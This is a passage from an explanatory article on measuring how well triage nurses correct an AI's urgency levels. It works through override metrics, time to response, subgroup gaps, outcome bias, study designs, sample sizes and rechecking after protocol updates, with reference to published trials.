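| Share of AI misses corrected | Critical patients moved up / critical patients the AI missed | 30 / 60 = 50% |
| Yield of upward overrides | Critical patients moved up / all patients moved up | 30 / 400 = 7.5% |
| Harm rate of downward overrides | Critical patients moved down / all patients moved down | 6 / 200 = 3% |
| Errors left uncorrected | AI misses not moved up, and AI false alarms not moved down | 60 − 30 = 30 misses; 1,500 − 194 = 1,306 false alarms |
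| Change in sensitivity | (Critical moved up − critical moved down) / all critical | (30 − 6) / 300 = +8 points |
| Change in specificity | (Non-critical moved down − non-critical moved up) / all non-critical | (194 − 370) / 9,700 = −1.8 points |

Sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%, and specificity falls from 84.5% to 82.7%. The department catches 24 more critical patients but has 176 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional critical patient caught.

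The nurses' yield of 7.5% was about ten times what they would have achieved by picking patients at random, even though more than nine in ten upward overrides went to patients who weren't critical. Only 60 of the 8,260 patients whom the AI rated non-urgent were critical, so random upward overrides would have had a yield of 0.7%. Among patients the AI rated urgent, 14% were critical, so random downward overrides would have had a harm rate of 14%, compared with the nurses' 3%. A manager who sets a target for either figure without first working out the chance level may end up punishing good nurses.

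The yield and the share of misses corrected also need to be reported together, because a department can improve either one by neglecting the other. If nurses moved up only the 10 most obvious critical patients, their yield would be 100%, but they would correct only 17% of the misses. Moving everybody up would correct every miss, with a yield of 0.7%.

In each of the 30 uncorrected misses, the nurse either gave way to the AI or had independently judged that the patient could wait. A department can tell which only if nurses enter a provisional level before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the person switched. Suppose nurses first entered an urgent level for 12 of the 30 patients, then switched to the AI's level. For the other 18, they judged from the start that the patient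 could wait. Changing what the screen shows might prevent some of the 12 misses, but it won't prevent the other 18.

The same data give a measure that *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) calls relative self-reliance, meaning how often people rightly resist wrong advice. In a simple version for triage:

relative self-reliance = correct first levels kept / all correct first levels where the AI was wrong

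If the nurses had first entered an urgent level for all 30 patients they moved up, the figure for missed critical patients would be 30 / (30 + 12), or 71%. Measuring simple agreement with the AI can't provide this figure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that agreement includes accepting both right and wrong advice, but only accepting right advice is appropriate.

### Time to response and unrecorded overrides

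An upward override helps a patient only if somebody reaches her sooner. For each critical patient, the department can calculate:

time to response = time a clinician starts assessment or treatment − time the AI's level appears

It helps to measure the wait for a doctor in two parts, before and after the override. If the nurse takes 3 minutes to change the level and the doctor takes another 50 to arrive, a quicker override screen won't fix the delay. The longest waits matter as much as the median, because if 27 patients are seen promptly and three wait over an hour, the median will still be short.

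An evaluation has to measure the time until a human acts, not just the time until the AI raises an alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Its alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. But dispatchers who saw the alerts took 1.72 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, compared with 1.70 minutes for those who didn't. Measuring alert times alone would have overstated the benefit to patients.

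Average waits across all patients are almost useless for measuring whether overrides work, because moving one patient forward moves others back. In *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* (Hasselbalch, Pries-Heje and colleagues, 2019), two hospitals alternated between their usual scale and a simpler one that let nurses raise a patient's urgency by two levels or lower it by one without giving a reason. The simpler scale put 16% of patients in the second most urgent category, and the usual one put 29% there, yet average waits differed by only one or two minutes. That could mean staff ignored the levels, or that they saw the same patients in a better order.

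A department could check whether patients are seen in the right order by counting how often a critical patient waits longer than a non-critical one who arrived at about the same time. *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, a study of triage nurses across 108 emergency departments, found a "striking rate" of such inversions. If overrides work, there should be fewer inversions with them than there would have been under the AI's triage levels alone.

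Unrecorded overrides require an audit, in which reviewers compare the stored level with what staff did:

share of unrecorded overrides = overrides found only by the audit / all overrides found

If 500 audited visits contain 30 recorded overrides and reviewers find another 10 that were not recorded, the share of overrides that went unrecorded is 25% (10 of 40). For telephone triage, call recordings are the best source for finding unrecorded overrides. In a hospital, reviewers can look for signs such as a level 4 patient whom staff took into the resuscitation room within five minutes.

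Nurses can also steer the software's recommendation through what they enter, and the record then shows that they agreed with it. The systematic review *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* describes services whose operators could choose which of the software's algorithms to use. *Exploring the role of nurses in after-hours telephone services in regional areas* cites nurses who admitted following protocols selectively.

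Apparent agreement is sometimes temporary. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who had withdrawn a prescription after an alert later ordered it again, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. The triage equivalent is a nurse who accepts level 4, then reopens the form and changes the pain score until the software assigns level 3. To detect this, the software must store every level it calculates for a patient.

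These omissions also distort the other measures. If staff had treated 10 of the 30 apparently uncorrected patients as urgent without recording it, the true share of misses corrected would be 67%, not 50%.

### The same figures split by age

In the example, 180 of the 300 critical patients are older and 120 are younger.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 180 | 120 |
| Missed by the AI | 45 | 15 |
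| Misses corrected by nurses | 18 (40%) | 12 (80%) |
| Critical patients wrongly moved down | 4 | 2 |
| Missed after overrides | 31 | 5 |
| Sensitivity of the AI | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity after overrides | 82.8% | 95.8% |

Both groups gain about eight points, but the gap between them grows from 12.5 points to 13. That half-point increase is trivial, and correcting one more older patient would have removed it. The ratio between the miss rates grows much more. The AI missed critical older patients twice as often as younger ones (25% against 12.5%), and after the overrides the ratio was about four to one (17% against 4%). Both comparisons use the same patients, so a department should publish the counts so that readers can make both.

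The share of misses corrected is the most useful row for deciding what to do. Nurses corrected 80% of the misses among younger patients but only 40% among older ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with these small numbers. It suggests that the older patients the model misses are also hard for nurses to recognise. Telling nurses to override more often would probably add false alarms without closing the gap, but adding a question about recent loss of mobility might help both the nurse and the model.

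Race, language and disability need the same treatment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study of sentencing in which age, race and employment predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. If 5% of the critical patients in the example needed an interpreter, there would be 15 of them, and the AI might have missed three. With groups this small, a department would need to pool data from several years or hospitals before it could draw any conclusions about its nurses' corrections.

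### An override changes the outcome used to judge it

All these measures assume that an override doesn't affect which patients count as critical. But researchers usually determine who was critical from what happened to patients later, which the override may have changed.

Suppose nurses moved up 30 critical patients, and earlier treatment keeps 10 of them out of intensive care. The records will show 290 critical patients, including 50 whom the AI missed, 20 of whom nurses moved up. The share of misses corrected falls from 50% to 40%, the yield falls from 7.5% to 5%, and the gain in sensitivity falls from 8 points to under 5. All three measures get worse even though the nurses did the same work and kept 10 people out of intensive care.

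The bias can also make overrides look better than they are. Suppose doctors admit 10 of the non-critical patients to intensive care for observation, mainly because a nurse had put them at level 2. These patients are then recorded as critical, which brings the totals to 310 critical patients and 40 corrected misses and raises the measured gain in sensitivity to 11 points. Depending on which effect is larger, the same overrides could appear to add between 5 and 11 points.

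Researchers who monitor clinical models have the same difficulty. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose alerts led clinicians to treat more patients. The model's true accuracy never changed, but when the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, its observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%, in relative terms. A hospital that relied on those figures might withdraw a tool because it was preventing the outcomes it predicted. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes the same problem with a sepsis warning system that estimates who will go into septic shock without extra treatment. Once clinicians give a patient the extra treatment, nobody can observe whether that patient would have gone into shock without it.

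Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much the treatment lowers the risk, then using that estimate to add back the outcomes it prevented. This works well in their simulations. It is harder in triage, where the "treatment" is being seen sooner, which could save a patient in septic shock but do nothing for one with a broken wrist. Their method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, so patients without an alert get the same care they would have had without the model. In triage, a low-urgency level also affects care, because the patient waits longer.

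A simpler partial remedy is to choose an outcome that the decision has had little time to affect. Spangler and colleagues judged dispatchers by the first vital signs the ambulance crew recorded, before treatment could change them. They had trained the model on other outcomes, so the measure didn't favour the model over the dispatchers. It was still imperfect, because the patient who didn't get the first ambulance had longer to deteriorate. An emergency department could use the first full set of vital signs taken in the cubicle, but these would miss a patient with a torn aorta and a normal pulse.

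*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a hospital has to define the causal effect it wants to measure before deciding whether ordinary records are enough. Finding out whether nurses moved the right patients requires a different study from finding out whether patients did better because nurses could move them.

### Five study designs compared

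| Design | What it measures well | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Which patients the nurse and the AI each miss | How nurses respond to the AI's level |
| Blinded re-assessment | Errors among both accepted and overridden levels | Whether patients benefited |
| Planted test cases | How often nurses catch a known error | How they behave with a full waiting room |
| Staggered rollout | The effect of the whole system on patients | Which part of the system caused it |
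| Randomised display | What seeing the AI's level does to nurses' decisions | What would happen with no nurse involved, except within a range |

In silent running, the AI calculates a level for every patient, but nobody at the triage desk sees it. Because the AI can't influence nurses' decisions or the outcomes, this is the cleanest way to find out whether nurses and the AI miss the same patients. It can also reveal that a model doesn't work at all. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had an area under the curve of 0.90 in development but only 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. The patients' ages and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91. However, silent running contains no overrides, and nurses may become worse at spotting the AI's errors once they can see its levels. *Clinical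 AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, reports that hospitals have no standard way to run a silent trial.

In blinded re-assessment, clinicians assign each patient a triage level using only what was known at triage, without seeing the AI's level or the nurse's. The sample has to include patients whose AI level the nurse accepted. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study in Riyadh, compared ChatGPT with emergency physicians. A blinded consultant reviewed a case only when the two disagreed, so the consultant never saw cases where both agreed on a level that was too low. In the 10,000-visit example, a review of overrides alone would find 36 critical patients and show that nurses were right about 30 of them, or 83%. It would miss another 30 critical patients whom nobody moved up.

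A purely random sample is fairer but inefficient. Only 30 of the 7,860 accepted non-urgent patients are critical, so a sample of 500 would contain about two of them. Reviewers could instead look at every accepted patient who died, went to intensive care or came back within three days, and at one in 20 of the rest. Each error they find in the one-in-20 sample then represents about 20 errors in the department.

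Random samples work better for common errors. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed 1,294 randomly selected recordings of Danish out-of-hours calls. They found clinically relevant undertriage in 3.7% of calls that nurses handled with decision software and in 7.3% of calls that general practitioners handled. The physicians could identify undertriage even when nobody had been harmed, but they couldn't learn from a recording what the caller had left out.

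Planted test cases are fictional patients shown with a triage level that the testers know to be wrong. They help because real errors are rare. If 40 nurses each see 10 wrong levels, the department has 400 chances to observe a correction, compared with 60 in 10,000 real visits. The set should also contain many correct levels, or nurses will learn to reject everything. Nobody should show a false level for a real patient, so the cases belong in a training session or a simulated queue. Nurses will know that they are being tested and will probably look harder, so the result is an upper limit on how often they would correct errors in real visits.

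In a staggered rollout, departments or nurses start using the AI on different dates, in random order. During the rollout, some have it and others don't, so a winter surge affects both groups. The before-and-after study of the three American departments lacked this protection.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose randomising when people stop using the algorithm as well as when they start. Some people use it throughout and some never do. This makes it possible to measure how staff change with experience, which only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed had dealt with. Here is how it might look for triage, with invented figures:

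| Nurses | Critical patients caught |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| First shift with the AI | 86% |
| Six months with the AI | 83% |
| AI taken away after six months | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 6 points, and habituation reduces it by 3, leaving an overall gain of 3. The last row shows a loss of skill. After nurses have relied on the AI for six months, their catch rate without it is 3 points lower than that of nurses who never had it. A department with these results should keep the AI but worry about how its nurses will perform during an outage.

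When the display is randomised, the software calculates a triage level for every patient but shows it to nurses for only some of them, chosen at random. Spangler and colleagues tested this with dispatchers, who agreed with the model's choice 54.0% of the time when it was hidden and 80.9% when they could see it, so the display changed at least a quarter of their decisions. It also raised the share of correct choices from 62.5% to 68.3%. Neither effect could have been measured from the 19% override rate alone.

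Ben-Michael and colleagues show how this design can compare decisions made by a person alone, a person with the AI, and the AI alone. It directly estimates the difference between a person deciding with and without the AI. It gives only a range for the AI alone, because a person makes every final decision in the trial. A triage trial with an AI-alone group would have to ignore nurses who said a patient was dying, and no ethics committee should allow that.

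Randomising by patient can also overstate the AI's benefit. A nurse who sees the AI's level for some patients may lose skill, and then do worse with patients for whom it is hidden. In the extreme case, using the invented figures above, the trial would compare 83% with 77% and report a gain of 6 points when the true gain is 3. Spangler and colleagues looked for changes over time among cases where the AI's level was hidden and found none in almost four years. Other staff could respond differently, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of the experiment affects how closely people follow an algorithm.

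Staff may also try to get around the randomisation. In the Swedish trial, 350 comparisons were invalid because the dispatcher ran a new one with the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the model's choice had been hidden. That is more than chance would explain, and it suggests that some dispatchers tried again in the hope of seeing the choice.

Withholding the AI's triage level from clinicians becomes harder to defend once they depend on it. Ansari and colleagues warn that patients whose AI level is hidden may then be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. The best time to randomise is therefore at the start, when nobody knows whether the AI helps. Fixed minimum levels, such as red for a patient having a seizure, can apply to patients in both groups.

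Most departments could sensibly begin with a silent period, followed by a staggered or randomised start, then regular blinded review for as long as the AI is in use. Planted cases can be used at every stage. This order is an inference from the strengths of each design. There is still little evidence from real trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, found one randomised trial among five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions.

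### How many visits a study needs

Critical patients are rare and missed ones rarer, so studies of misses have to be large. In the example, 12% of critical patients are still missed after overrides. Suppose the department redesigns the override screen and wants to know whether that figure has fallen. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

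Here n is the number of critical patients needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares missed with the old and new screens. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Since 3% of visits are critical, dividing n by 0.03 gives the number of visits needed in each group.

| Share missed, old screen to new | Critical patients per group | Visits per group | Time for both groups at 200 visits a day |
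|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 6% | 353 | 11,800 | 4 months |
| 12% to 9% | 1,635 | 54,500 | 18 months |
| 12% to 10% | 3,840 | 128,000 | 3.5 years |

A single department can detect a halving of misses, but it needs other departments to join the study to detect a smaller reduction. A study that randomises nurses instead of patients needs even more visits, because each nurse's strengths and weaknesses affect all of that nurse's patients.

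Deaths are rarer than misses, so a study needs more patients to detect a change in them. At the Bergen hospital, Markussen and colleagues found that 0.06% of patients at the three less urgent levels died within 24 hours. A study would need about 157,000 such patients, split evenly between two groups, to detect a halving of that rate. The hospital triaged only about 119,000 patients to those levels in four years.

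Published trials confirm that large samples are needed. Hasselbalch and colleagues calculated that they needed 39,820 visits to rule out a rise of half a percentage point in 30-day deaths, and they included 45,347. Blomberg and colleagues ran their model on 169,049 calls to obtain 654 cardiac arrests they could analyse. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it can't rule out a benefit of five. The Swedish trial stopped at 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500, and its main result was so close to the significance threshold that a different random seed for filling in missing data could make it non-significant.

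A department can find out much faster whether nurses' final levels are better than the AI's by comparing the two levels for the same patients. Only patients whose level the nurse changed count in this comparison. In the example, nurses moved 30 critical patients up and 6 down. A split that uneven would hardly ever occur by chance, and at 200 visits a day the data take 50 days to collect. The comparison still has the causal problem, because the nurse's level determined the care, but a department that wants some evidence this quarter should start with it.

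### Measuring again after every software update

Results from one version of the software may not apply to the next. In *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) followed 280 people who had called an out-of-hours service in Alkmaar, the Netherlands, about chest pain between December 2022 and May 2023. Within six weeks, 36 had a major event, meaning a death or an urgent condition such as a heart attack. The Dutch telephone triage protocol then in use had given 35 of the 36 a high urgency level.

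A revised chest pain protocol came into use in October 2024, after the study had finished enrolling patients. It included parts of a newer prediction rule, converted into a decision tree that nobody had tested on outside data. Manten and colleagues applied the revised protocol to the same 280 callers.

| | Protocol in use during the study | October 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Callers given high urgency | 231 (82.5%) | 94 (33.6%) |
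| Major events missed | 1 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Heart attacks and unstable angina missed | 0 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| False alarms | 196 | 80 |
| Specificity | 19.7% | 67.2% |

The update may not be this dangerous in practice. Triage staff hadn't asked several of the update's questions during the study, and the researchers treated any symptom missing from the record as absent, which probably made some callers look less urgent than they were. The 280 callers studied were only 22% of those eligible, and had more typical symptoms than the rest. Still, 22 missed events out of 36 is bad enough that the service shouldn't wait for a perfect study before checking.

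Under the old protocol, 49 of the 280 callers had a low urgency level and one of them had a major event, so a nurse who moved these callers up at random would have had a yield of 2%. Under the updated protocol, 186 callers have a low level and 22 of them had an event, so the same random overrides would yield 12%. The yield of upward overrides could therefore rise sixfold with no change in the nurses' skill. A manager might mistake this for an improvement while many more patients came to harm. Even if nurses corrected half of the 22 misses, 11 would remain, compared with one before.

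Nurses' habits could make this worse. Under the old protocol, 196 of the 231 callers rated urgent were false alarms, so staff learned that it was overcautious and that moving callers down was usually safe. If nurses kept this habit after the update, they would downgrade some of the few patients the protocol still correctly rated urgent. Nobody has measured whether this happened in Alkmaar, but the possibility is a good reason to tell nurses whether an update has raised or lowered urgency levels.

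Comparing the versions on different groups of patients would have been misleading. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (Manten, De Clercq and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,433 people who called the same service in 2017, when the protocol missed 40 of 235 major events, or 17%. The later figure of one in 36 is much lower, but the callers in that study were a selected group at higher risk, and some of the difference could be chance. The fairest test is to run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks, with staff asking both sets of questions, so that every caller gets an urgency level from each version. This makes each call longer, so a busy service might do it for one call in five.

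After the new version goes live, some warning signs appear much sooner than others. The share of callers given a high urgency level would have dropped from 82% to 34%, and at about seven chest pain calls a day, the service would have seen that within a week or two without needing any diagnoses. The number and direction of overrides are the next sign. Nurses should override more often if they notice the problem. Diagnoses take longer, because the service would need about six weeks of calls to collect 36 major events and another six weeks to follow up the last callers.

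*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a "canary" when the main outcome takes a long time to observe, such as survival at 5 days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. For triage, the service could check how many low-urgency callers called back or went to hospital within three days. A rise after an update wouldn't prove that the update caused it, but it would justify going back to the old version while the service investigated.

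Each update should therefore start a new set of counts, with the version stored beside every level. So should a changed cut-off, a new minimum level or a redesigned override screen, since any of these can change which patients nurses move to another level. Retraining the same model on newer data is also an update. Spangler and colleagues retrained their model twice during the trial, then checked its accuracy in the months after an update and found no decline. Few hospitals seem to be as careful, or at least few publish such checks. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

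Frequent model updates can make this impossible. If a supplier changes the model every month, a department with 200 visits a day will see about 180 critical patients per version, of whom the AI in the example would miss 36. That is enough to detect a failure as large as the one in the Dutch data, but not a rise in misses from 12% to 15%. A hospital could ask its supplier to update less often, or to pool results from every hospital that uses the same version.
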